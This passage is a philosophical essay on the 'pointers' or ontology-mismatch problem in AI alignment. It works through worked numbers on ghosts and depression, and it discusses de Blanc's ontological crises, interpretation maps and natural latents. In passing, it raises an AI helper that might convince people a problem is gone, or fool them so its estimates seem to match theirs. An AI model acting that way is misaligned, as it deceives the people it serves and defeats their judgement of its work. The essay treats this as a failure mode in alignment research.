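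The rule has little effect when few of the old possibilities remain. In another of their examples, an injured athlete thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month. He then discovers that it is highly addictive, and that taking it means he will certainly miss next month and may never compete again. Only one of his original possibilities remains, so the rule doesn't restrict how he divides his credence between it and the new one.

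It would restrict the sisters' aunt even less if she had always been certain that the ghosts existed. Every possibility she had considered live would be ruled out. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, "I tell the truth and there are no ghosts" would have had no desirability for her beforehand, so she would have no earlier preference to guide her. Savage's theory would give her one, because it requires her to have ranked consequences in a world without ghosts even when she thought such a world impossible, but it is hard to believe that a real person would have done so.

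### Not trusting one's own reaction

The sisters' case corresponds to Demski's second reading, in which a belief in ghosts supports most of a person's morality. If a person's beliefs and values already include how she would change on learning that there are no ghosts, an AI can learn those too, and the discovery poses no special problem for it. So Demski adds a further condition. The person doesn't know what she would do with herself if there were no ghosts. She would eventually settle on something to believe and something to do, but she doesn't trust in advance that her reaction would be a good one. Demski describes three ways it might go:

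- She drops the explanations that mention ghosts and keeps her values as they are.
- She drops every value she explained by ghosts and keeps what is left, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- She tries to work out which values she would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

An AI could predict her reaction perfectly and still not know whether to act on it. Demski says she needs "philosophical help to figure out how to update" and sees this as the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

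Reflection doesn't provide that help. Suppose she considers only the first two reactions. Telling the truth is worth 3 if she should keep her values and 0 if she should drop them, and the lie is worth 2 either way. If p is her credence that she should keep them, she should tell the truth when 3p > 2, that is, when p > 2/3. But p is not her credence that she will keep them. Under Steele and Stefánsson's principle, she should defer to a later self who is more aware and otherwise no worse, and she doubts that her later self would qualify. If Thoma's argument applies here, there may also be no fact yet about which reaction fits her values best, in which case p would not be a credence in anything.

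One reader of Demski's post thought the difficulty was contrived. The reader argued that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, even if she often mentions ghosts when explaining them. When she stops believing in ghosts, she will still protect her family because she cares about her family. The reader could imagine a mind whose values nearly all depended on something that didn't exist, but saw no reason to be especially concerned about that possibility.

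This is plausible for most people, who often give reasons for what they would do anyway, and the older sister is an example. But the reply works only if the person already has other values strong enough to guide her once she stops believing in ghosts. The younger sister has no other values that favour honesty, and she might be horrified to learn beforehand that she would become a liar. The reply also gives an AI no way to tell which sister it is serving.

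Smaller cases show how hard it can be to tell. Another reader gave the example of someone who lights incense for the ghosts. She may do it only for them, or partly because her neighbours do it or because she likes the smell. If there are no ghosts, something else must explain why she lights it, and some of the other explanations may be values worth serving. The reader thought that people's values are usually unsettled in this way and rarely precise. If so, Demski's last reading describes an ordinary condition that is easier to notice when someone loses an important belief.

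All of these readings assume the person has learned that there are no ghosts. Suppose she finds out instead that the footsteps were the house settling, and that the disapproval she felt after telling a lie was her memory of her grandmother's voice. She could conclude that there are no ghosts, or that a ghost is the influence the dead have on the living and her grandmother's ghost is as real as ever. Physicists gave up the aether when experiments went against it, but they kept the atom, whose name means "indivisible", after learning to split it. Her credence that ghosts exist goes to zero only if she treats ghosts as physicists treated the aether, and neither Savage's axioms nor Bolker's determines whether she should.

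## Depression: a helper who does not share the concept that is valued

The symptoms of depression, such as sleeping badly, losing one's appetite and seeing no point in getting up, are clearly real. Whether a single thing causes them all is an open question, though people usually talk as if one does. According to Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, many psychologists think of depression as a set of problems that keep one another going. For example, a man who lies awake is tired the next day, so he does less and broods more, and then he lies awake again.

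Demski compares two models of five variables. The first links every pair of variables, while the second uses a single hidden variable to account for all the correlations. If the five are yes-or-no symptoms, the first model can need 31 probabilities, since there are 32 combinations of symptoms and their probabilities add up to 1. The second needs only 11, one for depression and two for each symptom, so it is much easier to keep in mind. But it also includes whether the person has depression, which could in principle be different even if all five symptoms stayed the same.

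In a passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), the statistician Brian Everitt wrote that latent variables contain nothing beyond the observed variables and the model's assumptions. He treated "verbal ability", for example, as shorthand for correlations between test results, though he allowed that scientists may find such variables useful. But someone who wants depression to end wants more than an end to the correlations between its symptoms. A drug that made the symptoms occur independently of one another would remove the correlations and leave people as sleepless and hopeless as before.

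Demski then imagines that people can't grasp the web of symptoms but still want to end depression. An AI that wants to help them understands every link in the web, so it should be able to treat them better than they could treat themselves. But its model has no variable for depression. It shouldn't settle for convincing them that depression is gone, which would be another kind of concealment. If it adopted their model, it would lose the knowledge that made it useful.

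### Averaging the hidden cause out

A follower of Jeffrey and Bolker might say that the helper doesn't need the concept of depression. The helper and the person both have propositions about sleep and appetite, and a proposition's desirability is already an average over everything the person is unsure of. Her dislike of depression should therefore show up in the desirability of each symptom, so the helper could learn those desirabilities and ignore depression. Demski doesn't consider this answer, and the numbers below are only for illustration.

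Suppose a woman has credence 0.2 that her brother is depressed. She assigns a value of −10 to his being depressed and 0 to his not being depressed. She thinks 90% of depressed people and 10% of others sleep badly.

| Possibility | Credence | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| depressed, sleeps badly | 0.18 | −10 |
| depressed, sleeps well | 0.02 | −10 |
| not depressed, sleeps badly | 0.08 | 0 |
| not depressed, sleeps well | 0.72 | 0 |

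The desirabilities of the two propositions about sleep are then:

- "he sleeps badly": 0.18 × (−10) / 0.26 = −6.92
- "he sleeps well": 0.02 × (−10) / 0.74 = −0.27

Suppose the brother sleeps badly, and the helper gives him a pill that makes him sleep and does nothing else. The helper calculates that his situation has improved from −6.92 to −0.27, a gain of 6.65. But the pill doesn't treat depression, so the woman's credence that he is depressed is still 0.18/0.26 = 0.69, and his situation is still worth −6.92 to her.

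The helper also goes wrong if it gives him the pill before anyone knows how he sleeps. In her causal model, the arrow runs from depression to sleep, so changing his sleep doesn't change his depression. The two calculations are

E[u | he sleeps well] = −0.27

E[u | do(he sleeps well)] = 0.2 × (−10) = −2.

The helper uses the first, but the woman would use the second. The helper would also undervalue a real cure. If a course of therapy had an even chance of ending the sleepless brother's depression but left him sleeping badly for months, the woman would value it at 0.5 × 6.92 = 3.46, while the helper would assign it no benefit.

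A follower of Jeffrey and Bolker can reasonably reply that the helper used the wrong proposition. The pill makes true "he takes the pill and sleeps well", which is a different proposition from "he sleeps well". The woman and the helper both understand the first proposition, and before anyone knows how he sleeps, its desirability for her is −2, because sleep that comes from a pill gives her no evidence about depression.

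This corrects the arithmetic, but the figure of −2 depends on her belief that the pill doesn't affect depression, so the helper would need her opinion of every treatment it might use. Suppose it knows of a treatment that breaks the link between lying awake and brooding, but she has never heard of it and thinks it does nothing. She will value that treatment at −2 as well. The helper's better knowledge of the symptoms can't correct her, because its model doesn't contain depression, which is what she wants treated.

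The same mistake is possible in Savage's framework. Let the states specify whether the brother is depressed and how he would sleep without help, and let the helper recognise only two consequences, "sleeps badly" with utility −6.92 and "sleeps well" with utility −0.27. The expected utilities are then:

- do nothing: 0.26 × (−6.92) + 0.74 × (−0.27) = −2
- give the pill: −0.27

The pill appears to be worth 1.73. Savage would object that "sleeps well" isn't a proper consequence, since it is worth −10 to her in some states and 0 in others. If the consequences also specified whether he was depressed, both acts would score −2, but the helper would then need the concept of depression, which it lacks.

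### Why a ranking does not identify a match

The helper faces the same difficulty as the botanist with the oak and the social worker with the missing friend. An algebra and a ranking don't determine which facts make a proposition true, or which proposition in someone else's algebra matches it. This general claim is an inference from the cases, and Demski doesn't state it.

Suppose the helper looks for its own equivalent of "he is depressed" and finds two candidates:

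- His symptoms would keep one another going even if his circumstances improved.
- He has been without hope for most of the past month.

The helper gives each candidate a credence of 0.2. For either candidate, 90% of the people who fit the description sleep badly, and 10% of the others do. Everything in the woman's table is therefore true of both. But if the helper's credence that both are true is 0.15, there is a 0.05 chance that only the first is true and the same chance that only the second is. A new job might restore a man's hope while his other symptoms continued to feed one another. Whether that counts as a cure depends on which candidate matches the woman's concept of depression, and the helper can't tell which from her table.

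More observations would narrow the choice but might not settle it. Factor analysis is a standard statistical method for inferring hidden quantities from correlated scores. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats it as a minimal model of generative neural networks. The scores do not uniquely determine the hidden quantities, even when the number of quantities is known and the usual technical conditions hold.

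This indeterminacy can be large. We can split a hidden measure of severity into the part that the symptom scores predict and a remainder that is uncorrelated with all of them. Reversing the sign of the remainder gives a new variable that has the same correlation with every symptom and fits the model equally well. If the scores predict 75% of the variance in severity, the correlation between the two versions is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the scores predict only half, the two versions are uncorrelated.

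One reader of Wentworth's post thought that language would solve the problem, because an AI that understands English should know what people mean when they tell it which variable they care about. Another reader replied that the AI might use the same word for something else, as physicists have done with "gravity" in successive theories. Wentworth replied that an AI can know what he means without doing it, which the first reader considered a separate problem about motivation. I think language would help a good deal here, since no competent speaker thinks "depressed" means "sleeps badly". But a doctor might use the word for either of the helper's two candidates.

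### Matching models by how they behave

De Blanc (2011) made an early proposal for translating values between models in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The paper concerns a single agent that replaces its own model. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

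De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives. Perceptions stay the same when the model changes, but the people who build an agent want it to change the world and not just its own inputs.

Instead, the method looks for a map between the two models. Each model has finitely many hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The map φ gives, for each new state s, a probability for every old state t. The value of a new state is then an average of old values:

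U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t).

De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map, which takes old states to new ones. One can translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, translate that result back, and compare it with the new model's prediction. The same test applies in the other direction, and to observations. De Blanc selects the pair of maps with the smallest total discrepancy.

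De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second square to the old second square, the fourth to the old third, and the middle square to the old second or third with probability about one half each. The right-hand end gets a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

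The translation works less well in the middle of the corridor. If the agent translates the new middle square into the old model and back, it returns to the middle with probability only 0.28. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the old model's four squares, then in the new model the middle square would be worth 0.496 and the fourth square 1. It isn't obvious that these values match what the agent wanted.

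De Blanc's method should avoid the mistake with the sleeping pill. Suppose the brother stops taking it. The woman's model predicts that he will sleep badly again with probability 0.9 if he is depressed and 0.1 if he isn't. The helper's model makes similar predictions, depending on whether the brother's other symptoms are still active. A map that matches these predictions will therefore treat a depressed man on pills as depressed, even though he sleeps as well as a healthy man.

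De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Even for the corridor, the computer search found several different solutions, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. The method also always produces a map, even when the best one is poor. Demski would prefer a helper that fails gracefully when no good translation exists.

It also can't handle values that no observation bears on. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not the names of the states. Suppose a model has one state in which the vanished friend is happy and another in which he is unhappy, and neither ever changes or produces any news. The two states have the same structure, so a map that swaps them, counting the friend's misery as his happiness, fits as well as one that doesn't.

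### One coarse model with many interpretations

A forum review of Wentworth's post, apparently also by Kosoy, noted the post's similarity to de Blanc's problem and outlined a different solution. In this solution, the person has a fixed coarse model, and her utility is a function of its states. Each hypothesis she considers pairs a more detailed model with an interpretation map, which assigns each detailed state to a coarse one. A detailed state has the same value as the coarse state it maps to.

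In the depression case, the coarse model might have two states, "depressed" with value −10 and "not depressed" with value 0. It leaves some probabilities open, requiring only, for example, that someone who is depressed now has a chance between 0.5 and 0.95 of being depressed next month. A detailed hypothesis qualifies if its predictions, once interpreted in terms of these states, fall within that range. Both a hypothesis with a hidden cause and one with a network of symptoms can qualify, so the person can have a utility function before she knows which is right.

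This requirement excludes some bad interpretations. If 30% of people who slept badly last night will be sleeping badly next month, "slept badly last night" can't count as depression. But if self-sustaining symptoms last until next month in 80% of cases and hopelessness lasts in 70%, both of the helper's candidates qualify.

The person can divide her credence between them, giving, say, 0.6 to the first interpretation and 0.4 to the second. Suppose her brother fits both descriptions. A treatment that breaks the links between his symptoms but leaves him without hope has a value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4. A job that restores his hope but leaves the links in place has a value of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0 = −6. The helper should therefore choose the treatment.

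This seems better than committing to one best translation, but no observation can change the figure of 0.6, because both hypotheses make the same predictions. They describe the same web of symptoms and disagree only about which part of it is depression. The review leaves open what an agent can be sure of learning when observation can't distinguish its hypotheses.

The fixed coarse model is another limitation. If the best future science found nothing that lasted in the way the model requires of depression, the person could not consider that science as a hypothesis. Someone also has to write down the coarse model and its permitted range of probabilities first.

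The review also argues that the helper should use the person's prior credences along with her utilities, since otherwise it might not be rational from her point of view to run the helper. But if she already acts nearly as well as her credences allow, a helper with the same credences might seem unable to improve on her choices. The proposed answer is that the helper has other ways to observe and act, such as using a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than she can.

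### Letting the person judge the helper

Demski doubts that people should want a translation. The woman cares whether the helper's estimate of her brother's depression tracks the truth, as she understands it. She needs to believe that the estimate is robustly correlated with whether he is really depressed. Correlation with her own estimate would be the wrong target, because the helper could achieve it by fooling her.

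She can trust someone else's estimate more than her own. Demski's example is a psychiatrist who has a degree in philosophy and a doctorate in research psychology, and who has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Suppose she thinks this psychiatrist correctly judges 95% of depressed people and 95% of others, while she correctly judges 80% of each group. If she judges that her brother isn't depressed, her credence that he is should fall from 0.2 to 0.04/0.68 ≈ 0.06. If the psychiatrist makes the same judgement, it should fall to 0.01/0.77 ≈ 0.01. She can make this comparison without understanding the psychiatrist's theory.

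The test also shows what is wrong with a helper that judges depression by sleep. While the helper only watches, its estimates correlate with depression. Once it gives everyone sleeping pills, it will judge that nobody is depressed, and her credence will stay at 0.2 whatever it estimates. She can work out from her own model that the correlation isn't robust.

But a person may trust the wrong expert. A charismatic quack also passes the test if she thinks he is right 95% of the time. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective, because hidden variables may not objectively exist and so it is up to people to decide what would count as a more accurate model of them. The test also doesn't explain how a helper without the concept of depression could estimate it.

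Demski allows that the helper might not need to share the concept of depression. It could follow a policy that people expect to do good, whether or not they think it tracks every variable they care about. It might even give up the concept and restate people's values in other terms, if their own standards for revising concepts supported that.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski argued that nobody should impose from outside a general method of finding correspondences, because how to handle these cases depends on the person's own preferences. Wentworth partly disagreed. He thought there probably is a general method, provided it can report an error when nothing corresponds, as with ghosts. But he agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

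### Variables that other models must determine

The woman's concept of depression might also meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for translation between agents. One piece of evidence they give that agents with different models can share concepts is that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have good candidates for what the words mean. Researchers have also found representations of human concepts inside neural networks.

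Suppose the woman and the helper assign the same probabilities to two groups of observations, X₁ and X₂. The theorem uses two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a container is a standard example. We can estimate it from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one part give us almost no information about those of a distant part.

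If the woman's variable is a natural latent, any variable of the helper's that satisfies mediation determines it. This is because X₁ and X₂ share information only through the helper's variable, and each is enough to work out the woman's variable. The helper's variable must therefore also contain the information about hers.

The converse also holds. The helper could use X₁ itself as its variable, since once we know X₁, it gives no further information about X₂. The woman's variable would then have to be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, so it must satisfy redundancy. This step is useful for Demski's case because a helper with no hidden variable for depression can use a group of symptoms instead.

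Real variables satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree, so the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem's error bound is the sum of the mediation error, which is zero here, and the redundancy errors for the two batches. The bias therefore determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

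The woman's credence of 0.2 corresponds to 0.722 bits of uncertainty about whether her brother is depressed. Suppose X₁ is how he sleeps and X₂ is how he eats, and that each is as closely related to depression as sleep was in the table. Learning either one leaves 0.364 bits on average. If the helper's variable satisfies mediation exactly, the theorem guarantees that learning it leaves at most 0.728 bits. This guarantee is useless because 0.728 bits is more than the uncertainty she started with.

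If each group contains five symptoms instead of one, and the symptoms are independent once we know whether someone is depressed, then each group leaves only 0.034 bits of uncertainty about whether he is depressed. The guarantee improves to 0.068 bits. With enough symptoms, the helper's variables must nearly determine whether he is depressed in her sense.

The psychologists Demski mentions would reject that supposition, since they think lost sleep leads directly to tiredness and tiredness to brooding. If they are right, depression doesn't satisfy mediation between symptoms in the same week. But X₁ and X₂ could be the symptoms in January and in March. If symptoms either sustain one another for months or subside within days, the two groups may have little in common except whether the symptoms are sustaining one another. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in systems like this, where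 one component of the state lasts and the rest is soon lost.

This favours the helper's first candidate, that the symptoms would keep one another going. Two natural latents over the same observations must also be the same variable under different names. So if the woman's concept of depression is a natural latent over the symptoms in January and March, the helper can identify it. But if she cares mainly about her brother's hopelessness in the past month, the theorem doesn't make the first candidate the right match.

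The theorem has two further limits for values like hers. First, it concerns probabilities on which both sides agree, and the helper may change those probabilities by acting. If it suppresses all five symptoms in one group, a rule for inferring depression from that group will stop working. The other group may reveal the error, but only if the helper leaves it alone. Second, redundancy requires that observations determine the variable. Nothing the man sees determines whether his vanished friend is happy, so he can't learn this from any natural latent over his observations. The theorem might still help a social worker find out what he means by "happy" from the people they both know.

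The wider theory has also had a setback. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 forum post, concerns a looser kind of natural latent, which the observations need not determine. One reader gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. Once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about the skin by looking at the mirror. You also learn almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin once you know whether the mirror is foggy, though you still don't know the exact temperature.

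The post claimed to prove that whenever there is a variable of this looser kind, there is also one that either observation alone approximately determines. In the example, that variable would be roughly whether the mirror fogs at the given temperature. A step in the proof was invalid and the authors could not repair it, but they published a new proof in August 2026. The theorems on translation don't depend on this result, since they assume redundancy.

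Even if the new proof is correct, the coarser variable may not be the one a person values. The woman presumably minds severe depression more than mild depression. If the symptoms show only whether her brother's depression is above some threshold, the helper can translate the threshold but not the degrees of severity on either side of it.

### Whether the Jeffrey–Bolker framework is needed

In the review of Demski's case against utility functions, Kosoy argued that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve the problem of ontology. The depression case supports the claim that it is not sufficient. The woman can value "he is not depressed" directly and have coherent desirabilities, while the helper still doesn't know what to treat.

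For the second half, Kosoy pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps utility functions but changes how an agent takes expectations. An agent may have a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and it evaluates a prospect by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. If the woman's credence in depression ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the prospect's value would be 0.3 × (−10) = −3. Utility depends on which computations are running in the world, so the agent can use the same utility function under different physical theories.

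Kosoy acknowledged that this solution has a serious drawback, the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never count it as bad that a computation is running. If minds are computations, the woman could still prefer her brother to be happy rather than depressed, but she couldn't think it better for a lifetime of misery never to occur. The review of Wentworth's post also raised doubts about whether it is reasonable to apply the theory to humans.

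The model with interpretation maps gives a simpler reason to think the Jeffrey–Bolker framework isn't necessary, because it uses an ordinary utility function with only two inputs, "depressed" and "not depressed". Its drawback is that someone must first specify how depression behaves, which Demski's test doesn't require. The woman can have a credence that her brother is depressed, given what the helper reports, even if she can't write down any model of depression.
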